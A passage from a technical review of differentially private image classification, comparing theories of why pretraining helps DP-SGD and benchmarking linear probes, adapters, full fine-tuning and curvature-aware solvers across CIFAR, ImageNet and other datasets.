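The formula treats clipping as a uniform rescaling of the gradients, which seems reasonable here because clipping without noise barely changed how fast the loss fell in runs with a ViT-Base trained from scratch and a pretrained ViT-Large. The formula also assumes an ideal learning rate, which nobody can compute privately. Bu and colleagues measured the fall in curvature rather than deriving it, so they don't explain why pretrained weights lead to flatter regions.

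### Well-separated classes

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse Meets Differential Privacy*, studied the features and considered only the final layer. They started from neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in a classifier's training, when the features of all images in a class bunch around a single point and the points for different classes spread as far apart as possible. Suppose a backbone did this perfectly for two private classes, with every image of one class at $e_1$ (a 1 in the first coordinate and zeros elsewhere) and every image of the other at $-e_1$.

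One noisy gradient step from zero weights then gives a large first weight and pure noise in all the others. Each test image is zero in every coordinate but the first, so only the noise in the first weight affects its score, no matter how many features there are.

Real features are less tidy. Let $\beta$ be the largest amount by which any coordinate of a feature vector differs from its class's ideal point, and let these shifts be random and average to zero. For $p$ features and $n$ training images, write $s = \beta^2p$. Wang and colleagues proved that one private step misclassifies a new image with probability at most

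$$e^{-n^2\rho/(2(1+s)^2)} + e^{-n/(8s^2+8s/3)} .$$

Here $\rho$ measures privacy loss and takes the place of $r^2$ in the earlier approximation for ε. The first term comes from the noise and the second from the limited sample of images. The number of features affects the bound only through $s$. If $\beta$ is at most $1/\sqrt{p}$, then $s$ is at most 1 however many features there are. In that case, a hundred images bring the bound below 0.1% at ε = 1 ($\rho \approx 0.02$).

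The typical $\beta$ measured on CIFAR-10 was about 0.10 for a vision transformer and 0.20 for a ResNet-50, both pretrained on ImageNet, after each feature vector was scaled to length 1. The transformer has 768 features, so its threshold is 0.036. Neither backbone meets the condition.

The gap is less serious than it looks. The proof uses $\beta^2p$ as a ceiling on the squared length of the shift, which is 7.7 for the transformer. But the shift is the difference between two vectors of length at most 1, so its squared length can't exceed 4. The bound also stays tiny with 10,000 images of two classes if $\beta$ is 0.10, though it then depends on the number of features again.

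The classes had not fully spread apart either. In a perfect collapse of ten classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class centres is −0.11, but the median cosine was 0.08 for the transformer and 0.11 for the ResNet-50. An offset shared by all the features could cause this difference.

Small shifts hurt private training more than ordinary training. If the shifts in different coordinates are independent, ordinary training keeps a dimension-free bound up to $\beta = p^{-1/4}$, or about 0.19 for the transformer, while the limit for private training stays at 0.036. If an adversary chooses the shift of each test image, the limit for private training falls to $1/p$, or about 0.0013.

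Adding the same vector to every training feature makes private training harder, even though it leaves the distances between classes unchanged. With two balanced classes, the offset cancels in the total gradient, so it doesn't affect ordinary training. But it lengthens each image's gradient, and DP-SGD has to scale its noise to the size of those individual gradients. If one class is larger than the other, the offset no longer cancels and can also be much larger than the signal in the total gradient.

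Wang and colleagues tested this with the transformer's features at ε = 2, dropping or copying features to change the dimension. Accuracy barely depended on the dimension. But when they added Gaussian noise to the test features, private accuracy fell sharply as the dimension grew, while ordinary training lost some accuracy, but the loss depended little on the dimension. This was a rather severe test, though they describe the noise as minor. A variance of 0.1 per coordinate gives the noise vector a length of nearly 9 over 768 features.

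The paper proposes two remedies. The first is to subtract the average feature vector, which removes a shared offset, at least when the classes are balanced. The second is to use principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the few directions in which the features vary most. With $K$ classes, $K-1$ directions are enough in theory, and a data owner can estimate them from public images. The condition $\beta^2p \le 1$ then relaxes to $\beta\beta_0p \le 1$, where $\beta_0$ is the error in the estimated directions and shrinks as the number of public images grows.

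In the CIFAR-10 test with disturbed features, keeping ten directions worked best and keeping 100 did not help. Those directions were computed from the private images without any privacy protection, so the result shows that the idea works but not how well it would work under a full privacy guarantee.

### Choosing a basin

Ganesh and colleagues think noise does most of its harm before a network has useful features. The loss of a deep network has many valleys, or basins, some much deeper than others. They suggest that during training the weights first move into a basin and then descend within it. Noise can send the weights into a poor basin at the start, but it does little harm once they are in a good one. Pretraining on public data would therefore help by bringing the weights into a good basin, leaving only the descent within it to be done on private data.

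They constructed a problem in which private data alone provably fails. The weights come in two groups, $\theta_1$ with $p^4$ entries and $\theta_2$ with $p$ entries ($p$ is now just a number that sets the size of the problem). The loss is

$$\ell = \ell_1(\theta_1) + p\,q(\theta_1)\,\ell_2(\theta_2).$$

Both $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ reward an accurate estimate of the average of some data. The factor $q$ is 1 when $\theta_1$ is in the right region and 0 when it is far away, so training gets no information about the second problem until it has roughly solved the first.

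In an example with $p = 100$, 100 public records, 10,000 private ones and ε = 1, the first problem has 100 million dimensions. The error of a private average grows with the dimension divided by $\varepsilon^2n^2$, which is $10^8/10^8 = 1$, so the private data doesn't help. Public data needs no noise, so the dimension doesn't matter, and 100 public records bring the error down to about 1/100. The second problem has only 100 dimensions, but its error counts 100 times as much. 100 public records are too few for it, while 10,000 private ones give an error of about 1/100 even with the noise.

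Running gradient descent on the public records and then DP-SGD on the private ones solves both problems. Neither dataset is enough to do this alone. A second theorem extends this result to any amount of public data from a different distribution, as long as that data contains the information needed to solve the first problem.

Whether public pretraining is necessary, as Ganesh and colleagues' title has it, depends on the amount of private data. In their first construction, $p^5$ private records would be enough without any public ones. For $p = 100$, that means 10 billion records instead of 10,000. The separation also doesn't require several basins, although the paper explains it in terms of them. Ganesh and colleagues show that it holds for quadratic losses, which have a single basin, if the weights must stay within a bounded region. In both versions, private training fails because the first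 problem it must solve has a huge number of dimensions.

Their experiments test the two phases more directly. They treated 2,000 CIFAR-10 images as public and the other 58,000 as private, and trained a small convolutional network. They varied how many of 200 passes over the public images came before private training and how many came after. Accuracy was highest when all 200 came before, although the gain levelled off after about 100. The same held for 20,000 images from CINIC-10, a related collection with the same ten classes. This fits the hypothesis, but it could also be because many passes over a small public set at the end overwrite what the network learned from the private images.

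A cleaner experiment used no public data and lowered the noise for one pass through the private images, either the first or the last, while keeping the total ε the same. At ε = 8, accuracy was 54.0% with the early reduction and 52.0% with the late one. At ε = 3 the figures were 49.6% and 48.0%, and at ε = 1 they were 46.7% and 46.3%, a difference within the margin of error. Early noise seems to do more harm, but a difference of two points explains only a small part of the gain from pretraining.

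To visualize the basins, they compared three speech-recognition networks: one trained without privacy, one trained only privately, and one trained privately after public pretraining. The pretrained network ended in the same basin as the non-private one, at a distance of 671. The private-only network ended 1,738 away from the non-private one, across a ridge of high loss. But it had also taken 20,000 noisy steps, compared with the pretrained network's 1,000, which would carry it further in any landscape. Ordinary networks with different random starts also often end up in separate basins and work equally well, so the ridge doesn't show that noise led the network to a bad basin.

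### Signal and background

Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, asked what a network learns from noisy gradients when it has to find the features itself. In their model, each image has one patch with a signal that depends on the class, such as a car's wheel, and one patch of random background. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the length of the signal divided by the length of the background. The noise in this ratio is the image background, which is separate from the noise that DP-SGD adds to the gradients.

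They analysed a two-layer convolutional network whose units respond with the $q$-th power of their input, with $q$ above 2. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, ordinary training finds the signal if

$$\mathrm{SNR}^q \cdot n \ge 1 .$$

Private training needs that and also

$$\mathrm{SNR}\cdot n\varepsilon \ge 1 .$$

So a smaller ε can require a stronger signal, and good features would help by making the signal stand out from the background.

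The extra condition is the stricter of the two only when ε is below $\mathrm{SNR}^{q-1}$. For a signal weaker than the background, this threshold is below 1, and most image experiments use an ε between 1 and 8, so the other condition is usually the stricter one. The paper's simulations fit this reading. With $q = 3$ and an SNR of 0.6, the threshold is 0.36. Private training followed ordinary training closely at ε = 5 and ε = 1, but at ε = 0.2 the network began to memorize the background. Raising the SNR to 3 prevented this. Unless the constants are large, the theory can't explain a penalty of 20 points at ε = 3.

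The other half of the analysis covers networks that memorize the background, fit their training images and fail on new ones. But in practice, De and colleagues found that their private networks could not even fit the training images.

The analysis also leaves out clipping, and the privacy guarantee holds only with high probability for data drawn from the assumed model. In the one test on real images, Ding and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 images and trained a ResNet-20 on them. Images with less noise gave better accuracy at each ε, as one would also expect in non-private training. They did not test a pretrained backbone.

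### Agreement, conflict and missing tests

The explanations based on gradient directions, curvature and separated classes are consistent with one another. If features collapse to ten points, the gradients of the final layer span at most 90 dimensions, although a layer on 768 features has 7,680 weights. Good separation therefore produces the low effective dimension that Li and colleagues need, at least for a linear probe. They also cite a concurrent proof that replaces the number of weights with the trace of the Hessian, which Bu and colleagues measured.

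The basin account fits the evidence less easily. In Tramèr and Boneh's convergence experiment, noise hardly changed the end-to-end network's learning curve at a low learning rate. The network learned slowly, but the noise did not seem to push it into a worse basin. The timing also differs, since Ganesh and colleagues expect noise to do the most harm at the very start, but Bu and colleagues found that private training from scratch began quickly and slowed down only once the curvature had risen.

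Comparing early and late noise reductions in a pretrained network could help decide between these explanations. Ganesh and colleagues point out that for convex problems, it is better to reduce the noise late in training than early. If a pretrained network starts in a good basin, late reductions should work better for it too. Ganesh and colleagues found the opposite in their noise experiment, but they used only a network trained from scratch.

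Only Wang et al. and Bu et al. tested their explanations on pretrained image backbones. Even there, the transformer and the ResNet-50 differed in architecture and number of features as well as feature quality, so the comparison shows only a correlation, across two networks, between better features and less harm from noise.

The explanations also lead to different choices about how much of the network to train. If the harm from noise depends on the number of trained weights, it is better to train only the final layer, but if it depends on curvature, full fine-tuning can also work as long as the loss is flat in the extra directions. *Characterizing the Training Dynamics of Private Fine-tuning with Langevin diffusion* (2024) models private training as a continuous random process and shows that, from some starting points, full fine-tuning does worse than a linear probe if the pretrained features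 are good. It proposes training the final layer first and then the whole network, with the privacy budget split between the two stages.

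## Training only the last layer or the whole network

Anyone with a pretrained backbone and a private dataset has to decide how much of the network to train. The final layer always needs training because the private task has its own classes. Training the layers below it lets the network adapt its features to the private images, but also adds noise to those layers.

### What each method trains

Training only the last layer instead of the whole network doesn't by itself change the formal privacy guarantee. A theorem in *DP-SAPF* (2026), a paper on private image generation, shows that DP-SGD gives the same (ε, δ) for a small set of weights as for the whole network if the clipping length $C$, noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps are the same. This is because clipping caps one image's influence at $C$ in both cases. Training fewer weights may still improve accuracy at a given ε.

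Training a linear probe starts with running every private image through the frozen backbone once and saving the features. Later steps use only the saved features, so they take little compute and the batches can be huge. De and colleagues used batches of 262,144 images for their ImageNet probes, but they had to give up random cropping and flipping, which would have changed the features at each step. The saved features need the same protection as the images, because the privacy guarantee covers only the trained layer.

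Full fine-tuning changes the backbone at every step, so image features can't be computed once and reused. Private training must also compute a separate gradient over the whole network for each image and add noise to the update for every weight. With a ResNet-50 variant, De and colleagues found that a private training step took about nine times as long as an ordinary one.

Adapters are a compromise. They train the final layer plus a few weights spread through the backbone. FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation) multiplies each channel $h$ of the signal inside the network by a scale $\gamma$ and adds a shift $\beta$:

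$$h \;\mapsto\; \gamma h + \beta .$$

Normalization layers already contain such scales and shifts, so FiLM can train those and freeze the rest of the backbone. *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification* (2023) reports 11,648 of these parameters in its ResNet-50 setup, or 0.05% of the backbone, and 38,400 in ViT-Base. The final layer of a ResNet-50 has more parameters than its FiLM layers, with about 20,000 weights for ten classes and 205,000 for a hundred, so adding FiLM to a probe adds little noise.

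Bias-only tuning trains the constants that each layer adds to its output. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Bias-Term Fine-tuning of Foundation Models*, chose these weights because their gradients are cheap to compute. Suppose a layer turns its input $a_j$ at position $j$ of an image into $a_jW + b$, and let $\delta_j$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The image's gradients for the weights and biases are then

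$$\nabla_W = \sum_j a_j^{\top}\delta_j, \qquad \nabla_b = \sum_j \delta_j .$$

Computing a layer's weight gradient requires the layer's inputs, which take up most of the memory in ordinary training. Bias-only tuning doesn't have to store them because the bias gradient doesn't depend on them. Bu and colleagues calculate that private bias-only tuning takes about half the arithmetic of private full fine-tuning.

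LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 768-by-768 matrix, the smallest version (rank 1) trains 1,536 numbers instead of about 590,000. *LoRA and Privacy* (2026) finds that a random low-rank projection can itself hide some information and so lower ε at the same noise multiplier. The theorem in *DP-SAPF* describes standard accounting, which does not count this effect.

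The table gives approximate figures for a ResNet-50 with ten private classes.

| Method | Weights that receive noise | Reusable between steps |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 20,000 | Features of every image |
| FiLM and final layer | 32,000 | Nothing |
| Biases and final layer | 49,000 | Nothing |
| Full fine-tuning | 23.5 million | Nothing |
| Probe, then full fine-tuning | 20,000, then 23.5 million | Features, during the probe |

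### The crossover on CIFAR-100

De and colleagues compared training only the last layer with training the whole network, using a Wide-ResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels. They pretrained it on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of the CIFAR images. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000. The figures are medians of five runs.

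| ε | CIFAR-10, last layer | CIFAR-10, all layers | CIFAR-100, last layer | CIFAR-100, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.1% | 94.8% | 70.3% | 67.4% |
| 2 | 93.6% | 95.4% | 73.9% | 74.7% |
| 4 | 94.0% | 96.1% | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 96.6% | 77.6% | 81.8% |

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, training only the last layer and fine-tuning the whole network both score at least 36 points higher than the same group's training from scratch. Raising ε from 1 to 8 adds only 1.1 points to last-layer training, so the frozen features limit it much more than the noise does. Full fine-tuning does better at every privacy budget because it can adapt those features.

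Noise matters much more on CIFAR-100, where the final layer has to learn ten times as many classes as on CIFAR-10 from a tenth as many images each. It also hurts full fine-tuning more than the probe: raising ε from 1 to 8 improves full fine-tuning by 14.4 points and the probe by 7.3. At ε = 1 this extra damage outweighs the benefit of adapting the features, but by ε = 2 it no longer does.

Clipping probably contributes to the crossover. DP-SGD clips the gradient over all trained weights as a single vector. If the backbone's part of that vector is three times as long as the final layer's, clipping limits the final layer's gradient to a length of 0.32$C$, whereas in a probe it could reach $C$. The final layer gets the same noise in both cases, so full fine-tuning weakens the signal relative to the noise in the only layer trained from scratch. De and colleagues did not test this, but *On Optimal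 Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (Rehn, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that full fine-tuning of vision transformers produces much longer gradients than adapters do.

*SPARTA* (Makni, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies of 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and 85.1% on CIFAR-100 for the same architecture without privacy, also pretrained on small ImageNet images. By a rough comparison with those figures, the full fine-tuning by De and colleagues loses about 1 point on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and 3 points at ε = 1. It loses more on CIFAR-100, which has more classes and fewer images of each, at about 3 points for ε = 8 and 18 points for ε = 1.

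### A small penalty on a weaker model

De and colleagues also tested both methods with and without privacy on Places-365, a set of 1.8 million scene photographs in 365 categories. Their backbone was a ResNet-50 variant pretrained on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million labelled images.

| Trained part | Without privacy | At ε = 8 | Privacy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 54.5% | 54.4% | 0.1 points |
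| All layers | 57.0% | 55.1% | 1.9 points |

A data owner choosing between methods should compare their private accuracy at the same ε rather than their penalties. The probe has almost no penalty, but the fully fine-tuned model is 0.7 points more accurate under the same guarantee. A small penalty does not show that a classifier is accurate, since one that gives every image the same label has a penalty of zero. The probe's penalty is small because 1.8 million images are plenty for training a single layer, even with noise, and because the frozen features limit its accuracy to about 54.5% with or without privacy.

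The 0.7-point difference comes from single runs, so it is uncertain. If anything, the comparison favours the probe, because it was tried at three noise levels and full fine-tuning at only one.

### Training the last layer first

Full fine-tuning normally starts with a random final layer. The error signal reaches the backbone through that layer, so the early steps change the features in poorly chosen directions. *Characterizing the Training Dynamics of Private Fine-tuning with Langevin diffusion* calls this feature distortion. Its two-stage method, a probe followed by full fine-tuning, is meant to prevent it.

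The paper's theory covers a two-layer linear network that predicts numbers rather than classes. After long training, it bounds the expected loss by

$$\text{probe: } \gamma + k\sigma^2, \qquad \text{full fine-tuning: } \frac{\sigma^2\big((1+d)\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert + d\big)}{c} .$$

$\gamma$ is the lowest loss that any final layer can reach on the frozen features, $k$ is the number of features, $d$ is the dimension of the inputs $X$, $Y$ holds the targets, and $c$ is the convergence speed of full fine-tuning, which falls as the noise $\sigma$ grows. The probe's bound includes $\gamma$ however large the privacy budget is. Full fine-tuning has no such floor, but its noise term grows with $d$. Good features and heavy noise therefore favour the probe, while light noise favours full fine-tuning. The theory predicts that the two-stage method does best at intermediate noise levels.

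These are only upper bounds, so they can't prove that one method beats another. The bound for full fine-tuning also doesn't depend on how good the pretrained features are.

The experimental results mostly follow the predicted order. One experiment used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and made ten passes through CIFAR-10, with five for each stage of the two-stage method.

| Noise multiplier σ | Probe | Probe, then full | Full fine-tuning |
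|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | 95.5% | 96.8% |
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 0.3 | 61.1% | 66.1% | 53.3% |
| 0.5 | 61.1% | 60.8% | 40.7% |
| 1.0 | 60.4% | 59.8% | 30.9% |

I would not rely on this table's crossover points, though, because the training recipe is poor. The batches held only 64 images, so the averaged gradients were very noisy. The probe reached 82% without any noise, while Tramèr and Boneh's probe on another ResNet-50 got about 95%. By a rough calculation, σ = 0.5 gives an ε of about 8 here, and σ = 0.1 gives no useful privacy guarantee. So full fine-tuning beats the probe here only where there is hardly any privacy, whereas De and colleagues found it ahead on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 1.

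Results on a Wide-ResNet pretrained on synthetic images give better evidence for the two-stage method. With the settings Tang and colleagues used for their CIFAR-10 record at ε = 1, the probe reached 61.2%, full fine-tuning 69.1% and the two-stage method 72.3%.

If the noise stays the same throughout, splitting the privacy budget between the two stages means splitting the passes through the data. In the private ResNet-50 runs, accuracy first rose and then fell as the probe took up more of the ten passes. Without noise, every pass used for the probe lowered accuracy. The theory suggests a longer probe when there is more noise, but its formula for the best length contains quantities that a data owner would have to estimate from the private data. Choosing the split using a similar public dataset may be more practical.

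### How well adapters do

Adapters can adjust the features while adding noise to few weights, and this works well on large transformers. Bu and colleagues privately trained a ViT-Large for three passes through CIFAR-100. At ε = 1, training the last layer alone gave 86.2% accuracy, training all layers gave 87.7%, and training the biases with the last layer gave 90.2%. At ε = 8, the figures were 88.8%, 91.3% and 92.3%. On CIFAR-10, all three methods scored between 98.4% and 99.0%, too close to distinguish the methods clearly.

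A probe can fail badly, as in their test on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. They used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet to detect whether a person was smiling. At ε = 8, training only the last layer gave 66.2% accuracy, training the biases gave 88.2%, and full fine-tuning gave 91.0%. ImageNet's labels name objects and animals, so features that distinguish smiles would have been of little use in pretraining. Training the biases was less accurate than full fine-tuning, perhaps because the convolutions in a ResNet-18 have no biases of their own. On a related CelebA task, adding biases to the convolutions raised accuracy from 86.9% to 87.3%, compared with 88.4% for full fine-tuning.

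Makni and colleagues use the private data to choose which weights to train. Their method trains the biases for ten passes, then measures the size of the gradients in each row of the weight matrices over one pass, adding noise to the measurements. This pass uses as much of the privacy budget as a normal training pass. The method then trains the 20% of rows with the largest gradients. Measuring whole rows helps because some of the noise cancels in the sum. They tested the method on DeiT, a family of vision transformers, and on a Wide-ResNet-28-10, all pretrained on ImageNet. The results below are for CIFAR-100.

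| Network | ε | Last layer | Biases | Chosen 20% | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 2 | 58.1% | 69.5% | 69.6% | 61.2% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 8 | 58.3% | 69.8% | 70.5% | 65.9% |
| DeiT-Base | 2 | 66.4% | 78.2% | 79.9% | 78.2% |
| DeiT-Base | 8 | 66.7% | 78.5% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 2 | 73.4% | 72.8% | 73.6% | 70.2% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 8 | 73.7% | 73.4% | 74.5% | 73.1% |

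For the Wide-ResNet, "last layer" training also includes the scales and shifts of group normalization, which makes it much like FiLM. That may be why last-layer training does so well on the Wide-ResNet and so badly on the transformers.

Choosing carefully which weights to train seems to make only a small difference. In a separate test with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, training a random 20% of the weights gave 77.8% accuracy, compared with 78.8% when the weights were chosen with privacy protection and 79.3% when they were chosen without it.

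The table also understates how well full fine-tuning can do. De and colleagues got 81.8% on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8 by training all layers of the same architecture, compared with 73.1% in the table. Makni and colleagues used batches of 500 and a clipping length of 1 for every method. Rehn and colleagues found that full fine-tuning of vision transformers worked best with clipping lengths in the tens, so a fixed length of 1 may have lowered its accuracy. But they also note that full fine-tuning of large models typically does no better than adapters, and sometimes does worse when ε is small.

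Adapter size matters most at small privacy budgets. Rehn and colleagues trained LoRA adapters in ViT-Tiny on SUN397, a set of 87,000 scene photographs in 397 classes. Raising the adapters' rank from 1 to 16 lowered accuracy from 41.1% to 38.0% at ε = 0.5, but only from 65.1% to 64.8% at ε = 8.

In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, LoRA did better than full private fine-tuning in 11 of 12 configurations. LoRA's average gain over full fine-tuning was 10.0% when starting from ImageNet weights, 2.6% from weights pretrained in the same medical domain, and 0.3% from random weights. This fits the idea that adapters help by preserving good features, which a random network lacks.

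No single method works best in every case. *Fine-Tuning with Differential Privacy Necessitates an Additional Hyperparameter Search* argues that data owners should search for the best set of weights to train, as they do for the learning rate, though this search also uses some of the privacy budget.

### Better solvers for frozen features

Because a probe has few weights and a convex loss, it can also be trained with methods that would take far too much computation for a whole network. *Differentially Private Image Classification from Features* (Mehta, Krichene and colleagues, 2022) replaces DP-SGD with such methods, which take the curvature of the loss into account.

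Features from a pretrained network are highly correlated, so the loss curves steeply in some directions and gently in others. Gradient descent uses one learning rate for every direction, and a rate small enough to be stable in the steep directions makes slow progress in the gentle ones. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, which shortens the step in steep directions and lengthens it in gentle ones. It needs far fewer steps, so each step can use less noise for the same ε.

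The Hessian depends on the private images, so it needs noise too. Mehta and colleagues clip each image's feature vector to length $C$. With the logistic loss, one image can then change the Hessian for a class by at most $C^2/4$, and they add Gaussian noise scaled to this bound to every entry. Newton's method needs a new Hessian for every class at every step. With 1,000 classes and 1,664 features, that is about 2.8 billion entries per step, and the noise grows with the square root of the number of classes. Although Newton's method did well without privacy, it often did poorly in private training.

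Their solution, DP-FC, replaces all these Hessians with a single matrix, the feature covariance. If $x_i$ is the clipped feature vector of image $i$ and $\tilde g$ the usual noisy gradient, then

$$\tilde G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^{\top} + \text{noise} + \lambda I, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\tilde g\,\tilde G^{-1} .$$

The matrix depends on neither the labels nor the current weights $\theta$, so the same noisy copy can be used for every class and step. A run of ten steps releases eleven noisy quantities instead of ten. Inverting $\tilde G$ is post-processing, so it uses no additional privacy budget, and the term $\lambda I$ keeps the inverse from magnifying the noise in directions with little curvature.

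They also tried least squares, which solves for the final layer directly from noisy sums over the features, without iterative steps. One image affects only the shared covariance and the sums for its own class, so the noise doesn't grow with the number of classes. This method tended to perform best at very small ε.

The table compares DP-FC with DP-Adam, a version of DP-SGD that adapts the learning rate for each weight. DP-FC ran for ten steps, and the DP-Adam figures are the best results from runs of 1, 10 and 100 steps. Each step used the whole private dataset.

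| Private data | Pretraining data | DP-Adam, ε = 1 | DP-FC, ε = 1 | DP-FC without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 86.8% | 90.4% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-21K | 95.8% | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | JFT-3B | 98.6% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 54.4% | 64.9% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-21K | 80.7% | 82.7% | 84.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | JFT-3B | 83.9% | 88.1% | 90.1% |

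The better solver helps most with the weakest features, adding 10.5 points on CIFAR-100 after ordinary ImageNet pretraining. Switching to ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, helps even more. It raises DP-FC by almost 18 points and cuts the penalty from 6.5 points to 1.6. Both sets of features come from ViT-Base, so the gain doesn't come from a difference in architecture. The JFT-3B rows use a much larger network, ViT-G, so they don't isolate the effect of the data.

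A good solver can't make up for features that suit the task poorly. De and colleagues reached 70.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at ε = 1 by training a probe on Wide-ResNet features with plain DP-SGD. That is 5.4 points higher than DP-FC reached with the ViT-Base features, although both backbones were pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining at CIFAR's resolution may have helped the Wide-ResNet.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that better pretraining can help even more at stricter privacy budgets, but the largest backbone isn't always the most accurate. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.01, least squares reached 77.2% accuracy on features from ViT-Base, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and 74.9% on features from the larger ViT-G, pretrained on JFT-3B. ViT-G produces 1,664 features per image and ViT-Base 768, so noise must be added to nearly five times as many entries in ViT-G's covariance matrix, which could explain its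 lower accuracy.

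## Stronger backbones: from ResNet-50 to large vision transformers

A backbone that does better on its pretraining task usually makes a better private classifier. De and colleagues pretrained two Wide-ResNets on the same small ImageNet images. One reached 62.4% on ImageNet and, after private fine-tuning, 96.6% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, while the other reached 57.4% and 95.6%. They saw the same pattern in all their fine-tuning experiments. But a backbone can be better because of its architecture, its size or its pretraining data, and most record results involved changing more than one of these at once.

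### Private ImageNet accuracy in 2022

During 2022, the best private accuracy on ImageNet rose from 47.9% to 88.0%, in work led by Google and its subsidiary DeepMind. In January, Kurakin and colleagues pretrained their model on public scene photographs in *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy*. De and colleagues then pretrained on far larger collections, as did Mehta, Kurakin and colleagues (2022) in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Differentially Private Image Classification*, published in May. In November, Mehta and colleagues applied DP-FC, their solver for frozen features, to an even larger transformer.

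| Work | Backbone | Pretraining data | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Places365 | 10 | 47.9% |
| De and colleagues | NF-ResNet-50 | JFT-300M | 8 | 75.4% |
| De and colleagues | NF-ResNet-200 | JFT-300M | 8 | 81.3% |
| De and colleagues | NF-ResNet-200 | JFT-4B | 8 | 82.2% |
| De and colleagues | NFNet-F3 | JFT-4B | 8 | 86.7% |
| Mehta and colleagues (May) | ViT-Huge | JFT-4B | 4 | 81.7% |
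| Mehta and colleagues (November) | ViT-Base | ImageNet-21K | 8 | 77.1% |
| Mehta and colleagues (November) | ViT-Giant | JFT-3B | 8 | 88.0% |

Every result above 80% depends on Google's internal JFT collections. JFT-300M has about 240 times as many images as ImageNet, and JFT-4B about 3,100 times. Researchers outside Google can't download either, so they can't repeat the pretraining or inspect the images. Both teams removed copies of ImageNet pictures from JFT before pretraining. These results also can't measure how well a backbone pretrained on ImageNet would work, because ImageNet is the private dataset here.

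Only two rows use public collections. ImageNet-21K has 14 million images, but it contains all the classes of ordinary ImageNet. Places365 is a harder test because its photographs show buildings and landscapes, while many ImageNet classes are animals.

Kurakin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on Places365 to 55% accuracy, gave it a new final layer and fine-tuned it privately on ImageNet at ε = 10. With batches of 4,096 images, private training from scratch reached 20.6% accuracy and fine-tuning every layer reached 37.7%. Freezing the first three of the network's four groups of blocks raised this to 40.7%, but freezing all four lowered it to 36.9%. With batches of 65,536, freezing all four groups gave 38.0%, and training the last group as well raised accuracy by about ten points, to 47.9%.

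With JFT backbones, the advantage of adapting the features disappeared. De and colleagues found that training only the last layer of their NF-ResNets did slightly better than training all the layers, and with a ViT-Huge pretrained on JFT-4B both methods reached 81.0%. Features from a huge, varied collection apparently separate the ImageNet classes well enough without being adapted. The experiments don't show whether this is because JFT is larger than Places365 or because its images are more like ImageNet's.

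The most complete results on accuracy loss at different privacy budgets are for NFNet-F3, a convolutional network without normalization layers. It reached 88.5% accuracy without differential privacy.

| ε | Private accuracy | Privacy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.6% | 10.9 points |
| 0.5 | 83.8% | 4.7 points |
| 1 | 84.4% | 4.1 points |
| 2 | 85.6% | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 86.0% | 2.5 points |
| 8 | 86.7% | 1.8 points |

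At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one image changes the probability of any outcome by at most about a tenth, leaving δ aside. Even so, the private model is slightly more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without privacy. The penalties may slightly overstate the accuracy lost to privacy. The private runs trained only the last layer, while the non-private run probably trained the whole network, since its recipe included stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training.

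ViT-Giant lost even less accuracy. Its best result without privacy was 88.9%, and it lost 0.9 points at ε = 8, 2.1 at ε = 1 and 4.6 at ε = 0.1. The solver explains only a small part of this result, since DP-Adam reached 86.7% on the same features at ε = 8. The solver mattered more on the weaker ViT-Base features, where it raised accuracy from 71.0% to 77.1%.

### ResNets against transformers

Mehta and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of architectures in their May paper. They pretrained ResNets and vision transformers on JFT-300M and fine-tuned them on ImageNet at ε = 10, with ten passes through the data and batches of 131,072 to 1,048,576 images. At the largest batch size, ten passes take only about twelve steps.

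The transformer's lead over the ResNet depended heavily on the optimizer. A last layer trained privately on ViT-Base, using SGD with momentum and the largest batch, reached 65.3%, against 49.2% for ResNet-50x4, a ResNet-50 with four times the usual number of channels. The team then switched to LAMB, an optimizer designed for large batches. LAMB adapts the step for each weight, as Adam does, and then scales each layer's step to the size of that layer's weights. ViT-Base rose to 70.6% and the ResNet to 68.8%, cutting the transformer's lead from 16 points to less than 2.

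With momentum, the private ResNet beat the non-private one at this batch size, 49.2% to 46.1%. The non-private run was badly optimized, which makes it useless as a baseline for measuring the privacy penalty. I don't think the result shows that noise helps.

The next table therefore shows two non-private baselines. One uses the same optimizer and batch size as the private run, and the other uses batches of 512, which suit ordinary training much better. All figures come from training only the last layer.

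| Backbone | Pretraining data | Private, ε = 10 | Non-private, same batch size | Non-private, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
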